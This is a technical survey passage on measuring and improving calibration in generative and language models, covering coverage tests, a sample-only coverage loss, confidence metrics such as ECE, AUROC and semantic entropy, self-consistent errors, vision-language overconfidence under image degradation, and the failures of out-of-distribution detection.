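Remy, Rossellini and colleagues show in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) that many programs between this extreme and the correct answer also pass. Suppose a scan leaves the diameter of a tumor uncertain by 3 mm, and a program's estimates typically differ from the best possible ones by another 4 mm. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, a program that states an uncertainty of 5 mm has correct coverage, because 3² + 4² = 5². A better program could still give narrower ranges from the same scan.

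A tester can check whether the model uses its input by comparing predictions with the truth across cases. In the calorimeter study, DDNM's prediction rose by 0.61 on average for each extra unit of true energy in the block. If DDNM had ignored the visible cells, the increase would have been close to zero.

Errors in different groups can also cancel out. If half the patients are children, and a model's 50% ranges contain the truth for 70% of adults but only 30% of children, overall coverage is 50%. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would not notice that the ranges for children were much too narrow. Calculating coverage separately for each group that matters would reveal the problem.

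Raj and Esha did this for collisions with many particles and collisions with few, though they trained a separate model for each. DDNM's spread was 0.497 with many particles and 0.177 with few, and the widths of the z-scores were 1.03 and 1.06. The spread adjusted to the type of collision, and coverage was close to correct for both.

The same problem occurs within an image. Suppose two hidden pixels always match, and are black or white equally often, but a program fills in each one independently. Each pixel is white in half the samples, as it should be, so testing each pixel separately reveals no error. But half the samples have one black and one white pixel, which never happens in reality. The average of the two pixels also varies too little between samples, so its z-scores have a width of 1.41.

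GGD showed a similar mismatch in the calorimeter study. Its ranks were nearly flat for individual cells, but the width for the block average was 1.21. Its block averages also varied too much from image to image, since for each extra unit of energy it predicted, the true block contained only 0.76 units more on average. Users should therefore test the quantity they need, such as the total energy in the hole for a physicist or the size of a lesion for a radiologist.

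### Training for coverage

Remy and colleagues developed a way to train a model for coverage. Their method, published in November 2026, builds on a 2023 test called TARP, which ranks whole images instead of single values. The tester picks a reference image and measures how far the truth and each sample are from it. The truth's rank is the share of samples that are closer to the reference than it is, and over many cases these ranks should be evenly spread.

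If the reference doesn't depend on the measurement, a program that samples from the prior will pass the test. Making the reference depend on the measurement prevents this, but errors for different measurements can still cancel, as they did for adults and children. Suppose one way of choosing references gives 70% coverage for adults and 30% for children, and another gives 60% and 40%. Both average 50%. Using the first for adults and the second for children gives an average of 55%, which reveals the error.

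The new method makes such switches at random. During training, it splits the measurements into two groups, shifts the references differently in each, and calculates a penalty

∫ (F(a) − a)² da

where F(a) is the share of cases with a rank of at most a, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. It repeats this with many splits and shifts and averages the penalties. Since each penalty is squared before averaging, an excess under one choice of references can't cancel a shortfall under another.

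Remy and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average penalty is zero only if the model gives the correct range of answers for almost every measurement. This result applies only to the kind of data used in training, so the method doesn't protect against unfamiliar inputs.

The new method needs only samples from the model, whereas an earlier method also needs the probability that the model assigns to each answer, which many image generators can't provide. The two methods performed about equally well on four small simulation problems, where standard training already produced nearly calibrated models.

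For the harder image problems, the researchers trained diffusion models to recover a fluid flow, an image from a fast MRI scan and an object from the waves it scattered. They checked calibration with a separate score called Mira, which is 2/3 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one. All the models initially scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and further ordinary training did not correct their overconfidence.

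With the new penalty, all three models came within chance variation of 2/3. Two existing penalties that reward samples for being close to the truth and varied achieved this only for the fluid flow. On the scattering problem they reached 0.53 and 0.57, versus 0.68 with the new penalty.

A second measure, the average gap between the coverage curve and the diagonal, was less favorable, at 0.11 for the fluid flow and 0.28 for scattering. The best existing penalty left larger gaps, 0.17 and 0.35, but a gap of 0.28 still means that coverage was off by 28 percentage points on average. On MRI, one of the existing penalties had the smallest gap even though it was overconfident by its Mira score, so passing one calibration test is not enough to call a model calibrated.

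The new penalty made the spread 15 to 58% wider than ordinary training did. The average of the samples was as accurate as before on two problems and 0.8 decibels worse on MRI. Individual samples became 0.35 to 1.9 decibels worse, partly because the penalty corrected the overconfidence. The expected squared error of a sample is the squared error of the average plus the variance of the samples, so a model can improve its score on single images by understating its uncertainty.

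Remy and colleagues acknowledge that the wider spread may partly make up for errors in the average, as in the tumor example. For the fluid flow, the existing penalties improved the average by about 1 decibel and slightly reduced the spread, while the new penalty mainly increased the spread.

The improvement on MRI also depended on the number of sampling steps. The researchers trained the model with a sampler that removes the noise in 20 steps. When they used 100 or 500 steps, which should be more precise, the model became overconfident again and scored worse than one trained without the penalty. The penalized model had apparently learned to compensate for the errors of the 20-step sampler. Anyone who changes the number of steps after a calibration test should therefore repeat the test.

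## Measuring confidence in text answers

A chatbot's answer to a factual question is usually either right or wrong, so a tester can't compare the size of the error with a stated range, as they could for a pixel's predicted brightness. Instead, the tester needs the model's confidence in each answer, ideally as the probability that the answer is right, and then has to check how well these numbers predict which answers are right.

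### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer had a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.68. Long answers score low merely because they are long, so testers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.88 here.

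Token probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. A model may put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but split that probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

A simpler approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In a variant called P(true), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability the model assigns to "True" as the confidence.

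The tester can also ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree, much like drawing repeated samples of an image. Or the tester can train a probe, like the ones Ben-Levi and colleagues used to look for mirages, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right. Training the probe requires a set of answers already labeled right or wrong.

These methods need different levels of access to the model, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) calls black-box, gray-box and white-box.

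| Source of confidence | What the tester needs | Extra runs of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentage | The text of the answer (black-box) | None |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The text of the answers (black-box) | Usually 5 to 10 |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities (gray-box) | None |
| P(true) | The probability of "True" (gray-box) | One |
| Probe | The activations (white-box) and labeled examples | None after training |

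The black-box methods work with any commercial chatbot. Some companies also provide token probabilities, but probes generally require running the model on one's own computers.

### Expected calibration error

To check calibration, a tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten equal ranges from 0 to 100%. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

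ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total, and the sum runs over the groups.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 22 right. Accuracy is 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

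Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. The model in the example got 64 of 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 64%, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used the scores to find the 36 wrong answers.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average.

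The example has 64 right and 36 wrong answers, which make 2,304 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 18 = 756 pairs, and 1,152 pairs are ties, each counted as half, so the AUROC is (756 + 576) / 2,304 = 0.58. If every answer had a confidence of 64%, all the pairs would be ties and the AUROC would be 0.5.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. It would still be 0.58 if the model had stated 9% and 6% instead of 90% and 60%.

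*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen ways of getting a confidence score from 12 open vision-language models, using a small set of labeled answers to convert each score into a probability of error. After this conversion, every method had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, and so did a constant guess at the overall error rate. A tester who looked only at ECE would have concluded that no method was better than the constant guess, but the methods' average AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.74.

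### Semantic entropy

Two answers can state the same fact in different words, so measuring agreement requires a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use a language model to decide.

1. Sample. Ask the model the same question ten times. The *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, has to be high enough for the answers to vary. They set it to 1.
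2. Group by meaning. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together, and "Madrid" starts a new group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups,

SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is a group's share of the answers.

If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy when natural logarithms are used. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if no two agreed.

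This version counts answers, so it needs only their text. The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two perform about equally well.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run could produce a different one. Gemini 3 Pro's 200 diagnoses of missing scans varied in this way. But high entropy doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. If someone asks for any French city, ten different answers may all be correct.

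Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions on subjects such as trivia, biology and arithmetic. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, P(true) 0.698, and a probe 0.687. The probe did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

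One method for longer texts, such as biographies, splits the text into separate claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measures the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. In a test on 150 claims by GPT-4 about 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Grouping answers can go wrong. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of its answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

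Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this step is the main weakness of such methods. They tested a model trained to detect implication on pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence, and it rated the pairs only 0.29 out of 1 for similarity on average. General-purpose tools for comparing sentences rate answers with different facts as too similar. When the researchers changed only the key fact in an answer, such a tool still rated the two versions 0.91 similar.

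They therefore trained a small model to compare answers to the same question. It learned to place two correct answers close together and a correct and an incorrect one far apart. Using it for the comparisons improved results in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. The small model also processes each answer only once instead of once for every pair.

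### How the methods compare now

Seifi and colleagues found that the best method depends on the length of the answer. The table gives each method's average AUROC across the 12 models they tested, which have 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also gives the number of runs each method needs per question, including the one that produces the answer.

| Method | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | Cost |
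| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentage | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 11 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 11 |
| Combined method | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 3 |

*Token entropy* applies the entropy formula to the model's probabilities for the next token. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. The table row uses the highest token entropy in each answer, from a separate run at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, which the researchers used to generate the answers, it scored only 0.62 on short answers because almost all the entropies were near zero.

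Kernel language entropy refines semantic entropy by accounting for partial agreement between answers instead of sorting them into strict groups. It has little advantage on multiple-choice questions because ten answers usually fall into one or two groups.

The combined method uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It also repeats the question with an instruction to write "UNKNOWN" if unsure, and flags the original answer if the model does so. On average, it performed better than any single method and needed about a quarter as much computation as semantic entropy.

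Seifi and colleagues compared three methods across model sizes, and only P(true) improved as models got larger. Its average AUROC rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. The confidence percentages that models stated were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones at every size. Of the percentages the researchers could read, 80.7% were the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong.

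The confidence a model states may have little to do with the reasoning it writes out first. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the image description that the model Qwen3-VL-8B had written before giving its confidence. In roughly two thirds of cases, the probabilities the model assigned to the different confidence scores hardly changed. After training meant to improve calibration, this happened in 70 to 79% of cases.

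However, stated confidence sometimes works well. In tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia questions, slightly above the 0.81 of semantic entropy. On school math problems, their AUROC fell to 0.65, below semantic entropy's 0.74. Testers therefore have to check stated confidence for each model and task.

Probes do well if suitable training data exist. For Llama 3 8B, a probe called SAPLMA scored 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.82 on math, while semantic entropy scored 0.80 and 0.70.

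### Comparing an answer with good ones

Asking every question ten times takes a lot of compute. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande et al., 2026) describes a test that needs only one answer and its token probabilities. The test compares the token entropies of a new answer with those of answers known to be good.

The tester first collects good answers from the model and pools the entropies of all their tokens. Let F(z) be the share of these entropies that are at most z. For a new answer with average token entropy h̄ and highest token entropy h_max, the score is

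CES = √( F(h̄) × F(h_max) )

which stands for Calibrated Entropy Score. If 80% of the reference entropies are at or below the new answer's average and 98% are at or below its highest value, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98) = 0.89. The tester flags answers that score above a chosen threshold.

The highest value is included because the average could hide one unpredictable token in an otherwise predictable answer, such as the year in a sentence about a battle.

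The mathematical guarantees assume that the token entropies of a good answer are independent draws from one distribution. This isn't strictly true of language, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, once a model has written a person's first name, the surname may be easy to predict. If the assumption holds and wrong answers have higher average and maximum entropies, false alarms and misses become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. No test of this kind can work if wrong answers have the same entropies as right ones.

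Length also affects the threshold. Under the same assumption, the highest entropy in a good 10-token answer exceeds about 91% of the reference entropies on average, compared with about 99% for a good 100-token answer. A threshold that suits short answers may therefore flag too many long ones.

Labeling good answers takes work, so a second version pools all the answers without labeling them. If 10% of the pooled tokens come from bad answers, F is off by at most 10 percentage points at any point.

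The researchers tested both versions on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. The version without labels beat semantic entropy in 72% of these combinations, but it was statistically indistinguishable from semantic entropy and kernel language entropy in a comparison of all 17 methods. Its AUROC for GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.62 to 0.74.

The gain in AUROC over the plain average of the token entropies was small. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, the difference was at most about 0.02, and the plain average was sometimes better. F never reverses the order of two entropies, so applying it to the average alone would leave the ranking essentially unchanged. Any improvement in AUROC therefore comes from adding the highest value. The main benefit of F is that it puts scores from different models on the same scale from 0 to 1.

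The researchers built the reference from the same 500 answers they tested. This probably made little difference to the AUROCs, since the versions with and without labels scored almost the same. But anyone who sets a threshold this way should check it on new answers. The test is also weak for answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include many names and dates.

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues report 0.81 for semantic entropy with GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, while Villani and colleagues report 0.56. The studies sampled questions and judged answers differently. GPT-4o-mini also gets most trivia questions right, so the score can depend on a small number of errors. A tester choosing between methods should rely on comparisons within one study.

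### When the image gets worse

A vision-language model should become less confident as an image loses the information needed to answer the question. Its token probabilities usually fall on average, but they don't fall reliably for individual images, and its stated confidence may barely change.

In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, Muhamath (2026) used 176 questions about the color, shape, material or identity of an object in a photograph to test how accuracy and confidence change as the object is hidden. A gray rectangle covered none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the area around the object. As the rectangle grew, the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 64% to 36%. Its typical token probability, averaged geometrically over the questions, fell from about 73% to 57%.

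Covering an area of the same size elsewhere in the photograph lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, so the loss came from hiding the object, not from the gray rectangle.

Confidence was much less orderly for single photographs, rising at least once in 92% of them as more of the object disappeared. That figure overstates the disorder, because each photograph had four steps and any rise counted, however small. Confidence rose in 44% of the steps, compared with 53% when the rectangle was elsewhere and confidence hardly changed on average. A tester can therefore use token probabilities to detect a general loss of quality across many images, but a high value for one image doesn't show that the object is visible.

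Blurring the object instead of covering it gave similar results. Accuracy fell to 43%, and confidence rose in 42% of steps. Muhamath also trained a small add-on to produce a confidence that falls as evidence disappears. For covered objects, this confidence rose in fewer steps (30%), but the add-on's AUROC was 0.68, lower than the 0.77 of the original token probabilities.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 100 photographs of food. The model had to pick the dish from four options. Ferdous degraded each photograph in six ways, including motion blur, glare, compression and low light, at three levels of severity.

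Qwen2-VL-2B got at least 87% of the answers right in almost every condition. In severe low light, it got only 22%, about what guessing would give. Its stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in all conditions, so its expected calibration error (ECE) in severe low light was 0.65, the gap between 87% confidence and 22% accuracy.

The model's token probabilities were much better at picking out its errors, except in the dark.

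| Condition | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first row is weak evidence because it depends on how one wrong answer ranks. The rows for blur and glare are better evidence, though they are still based on few errors. In severe low light, the average token probability fell by only 6 percentage points while accuracy fell by 77. A second small model, SmolVLM, had the same problem: its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.54 in severe low light. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the model the photograph.

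Recalibrating a model on good images can worsen its calibration on bad ones. Qwen2-VL-2B was underconfident on the original photographs: its stated confidence was about 90%, but 99% of its answers were right. A standard correction raised its confidence and reduced the ECE on these photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. The same correction increased the ECE on images with severe low light from 0.65 to 0.76.

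These models are small, but larger ones can have the same problem. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, which calculates confidence from token probabilities, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2026) had a nearly constant confidence of about 0.999 on a standard set of questions about photographs.

Vision-language models can remain confident even when the image is useless. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced mammograms with unrelated or blank images, or removed them, so that the correct choice was to reject all the diagnostic categories. The models' confidence in their chosen answers stayed near 90 to 100%. The medical model MedGemma gave the correct category an average confidence of 60% when it had real mammograms. When it didn't, it gave about 95% to a diagnostic category and almost none to the correct choice of rejecting them all.

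A model's calibration can depend on the form of its input as well as the content. When *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with written descriptions, models became severely overconfident. Generating a new picture from the same description partly restored their calibration, although the picture couldn't contain more information about the original than the description did. Testers should therefore measure calibration with the kind of input the system will receive in use.

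### The same wrong answer every time

Methods that rely on agreement fail when a model repeats the same false answer. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if they all gave the right date. The token probabilities may be high too. The same problem occurs in images when a detail appears in every sample because it comes from the prior.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied how often models repeat the same wrong answer. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing. They tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors may therefore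 make up a growing share of all errors as models improve.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low score follows largely from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed. The other methods' scores are more informative. Token probabilities scored 0.46 to 0.63, and P(true) 0.53 to 0.75. Probes trained on the same set of questions did best, at 0.75 to 0.86, so the activations contain some information that the answers don't.

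A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on its activations and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the range from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Comparing the two models' answers directly is simpler. Suppose a model gives 100 consistent answers, of which 90 are right, and a second model agrees with 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. They agree on 73 answers, only one of which is wrong. Of the 27 on which they disagree, nine are wrong. The tester can therefore check the disagreements first, although disagreement doesn't show which model is right. This helps less if the two models learned the same misconception from similar training data.

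*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that a second model improves detection even when it is weaker than the first. To save computation, its method uses the second model only when agreement among the first model's answers is moderate. This skips answers that the first model repeats every time, so the method can't catch self-consistent errors. A tester worried about these errors should also send some of the unanimous answers to the second model.

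Outside checks can also be wrong. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, a method that looks up claims with Google scored 0.67 for Llama 3 8B and 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini on trivia questions, lower than semantic entropy for both models. A method that consults several models scored 0.93 on GPT-4o-mini's math answers but only 0.63 on Llama's trivia answers.

For some questions, though, nothing inside the model can replace a current source. Kang and colleagues give the example of how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year. A model without access to new information will keep giving the same number with the same confidence after he scores again.

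## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

The results of a calibration test apply only to inputs like those tested. A model that passes on adult brain scans may fail on an infant's scan, and the test would not reveal this. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to catch such inputs as they arrive. A program scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Testers often set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass.

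*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an input can be unfamiliar, covariate shift and semantic shift. For example, if a model learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs, a drawing of a dog is a covariate shift, because the appearance has changed but "dog" is still the right answer. A good model may classify the drawing correctly, so flagging it could be unnecessary. An airplane is a semantic shift, because the model can only answer "cat" or "dog" and both are wrong.

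### Ways to score an input

Many generative models can calculate a *likelihood*, the probability density they assign to an input. A low likelihood should mean that the input is unlike the training data.

Another score uses the features that a neural network computes from an image, usually in its second-to-last layer. The program finds the average features of each class in the training data, then measures how far the new image's features are from the nearest average. The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which divides the difference in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a new image differs from the average by 3 in the first and 10 in the second, its distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2.

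*Reconstruction error* requires a model that can restore damaged images. The program adds noise to the input, has the model remove it and compares the result with the original. The model should restore images more accurately when they resemble its training data.

If the system includes a classifier, the simplest score is the classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose.

### Why likelihood fails

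Likelihood can fail badly on images, although it looks like the most direct of these scores. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore assigned a typical house number a likelihood about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on.

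Two other types of generative model made the same mistake, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't help. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse mistake of assigning higher likelihood to the images of animals and vehicles.

A bell curve in many dimensions shows how this can happen. Take 1,000 numbers that each vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The log density at distance r from the center is

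log p = constant − r²/2

so the density is highest at the center. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is nearly always close to 1,000, and r is close to √1000, or 31.6. Almost all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the center. The center has e⁵⁰⁰ times the density of a typical sample, but the region around it is so small that samples practically never fall there.

The same thing happens with 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence is all heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect it came from a different coin.

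For images, the center is something like a plain gray square. Images of a single constant color had the highest likelihood of all under Glow, at 0.59 bits. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they lie closer to the center. Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the likelihood of the photographs by reducing their contrast. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximation that predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever values the model learns, which suggests that more training would not fix the problem.

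### Three repairs

One repair is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, average the negative log-likelihood over a batch of inputs and raise an alarm if

| average of −log p(x) − H | > ε

where H is the average for the training data and ε is the threshold. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the center differs from H by 500, so the test flags it easily.

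With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. The test can't detect unfamiliar inputs whose likelihoods match those of the training data. For example, a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave animals and vehicles almost the same likelihoods as faces, so even large batches didn't help.

Whether an input is typical also depends on which property you measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the center of the bell curve is very unusual when measured by its distance from the center, but ordinary when measured by the average of its 1,000 numbers, which is 0.

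A second repair compares two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to recognize DNA from bacteria that their model had not seen. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. It depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C in a sequence, which says little about whether the bacterium is new. They therefore trained a second, "background" model on randomly mutated sequences. The mutations destroy the patterns specific to each kind of bacterium but leave much of the overall composition. The score is

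log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. It did better than the existing methods they compared it with. For this to work, both models have to capture the background equally well, and someone has to find the right amount of mutation.

The third repair corrects for simplicity. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found that likelihood mostly tracks how far an ordinary compression program can shrink an image. They subtract the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension, so simple images no longer get an advantage. The table gives AUROCs for Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10. Values below 0.5 mean the score ranks unfamiliar images as more familiar than the training images.

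| Images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single colors | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Other kinds of objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The correction works very well for images much simpler than the training photographs, but it helps much less with CIFAR-100, which consists of similar photographs of different things. The last row should be 0.5, because its photographs are of the same kind as the training data. Glow's 0.62 there suggests that part of its 0.74 for CIFAR-100 comes from distinguishing images it trained on from images it didn't, which doesn't help detect new kinds of objects.

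### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on the likelihood problem, which suggests that none of the fixes has solved it. The problem may matter less outside images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that it is rare in tabular data.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) describes a way to improve how flow models, such as Glow, detect unfamiliar inputs. The method compares each input with stored training examples and perturbs it more if it resembles them less, which widens the gap in likelihood between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The method still worked when the flow model received meaningless noise instead of the image. The comparison with stored examples was evidently enough to separate the inputs, so the flow model's likelihood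 may add little.

Other methods examine the model's internal workings. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests the internal codes that a generative model assigns to inputs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that earlier fixes rely on only one or a few numbers, and instead uses the likelihoods from every part of its model. This method evaluates batches of inputs, so it could detect that a hospital has changed its scanner but not that one patient's scan is unusual.

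Li and colleagues argue that a better generative model will not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags values far from 0 on either side, for an AUROC of 0.86. Simply flagging high values gives 0.92, but that requires knowing that the unfamiliar values are high.

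They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Its training loss, which measures how well it removes noise, worked reasonably well for flagging wildlife photographs as unfamiliar but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them. An unfamiliar input therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong output, which is useful for image restoration but makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect from the loss.

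Scores based on classifiers have other weaknesses. A network that Li and colleagues trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, because its training had not required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54.

Classifier uncertainty was also poor at detecting unfamiliar images. The researchers tested 14 ImageNet models on three sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds set so that 95% of normal images passed. When the score was the probability of the most likely label, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed. The largest model did better but still let through 45 to 56% of the hardest set. The scores also tended to flag ordinary ImageNet photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct.

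Li and colleagues tested the language model BART, which had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of normal sentence pairs also accepted 95 to 96% of pairs based on image captions, about as many as a random score would accept. But the task was the same for both, so BART may have judged the caption pairs correctly, and flagging them might not have been useful. With chatbots, it is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar, because users usually don't know what the training data contained. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, concludes that out-of-distribution detection is unsolved and that a general solution is still far off.

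Training a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if the tester can predict what kinds of input it will receive. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.

### What models do outside their training range

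If the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the model may still make a cautious prediction. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that this happens with many neural networks, although people often assume they behave erratically. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted toward one constant answer, close to the best guess someone could make without seeing the input. For a model that estimates people's ages, this would be roughly the average age in its training data. For a classifier, it would be the share of each class in the training data, which usually means low confidence.

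The researchers saw this on eight image and text datasets. They traced it to the network's layers, which respond most strongly to patterns from the training data. An unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal that fades from layer to layer, until the output depends mainly on constants stored in the network. These constants roughly add up to the best constant guess.

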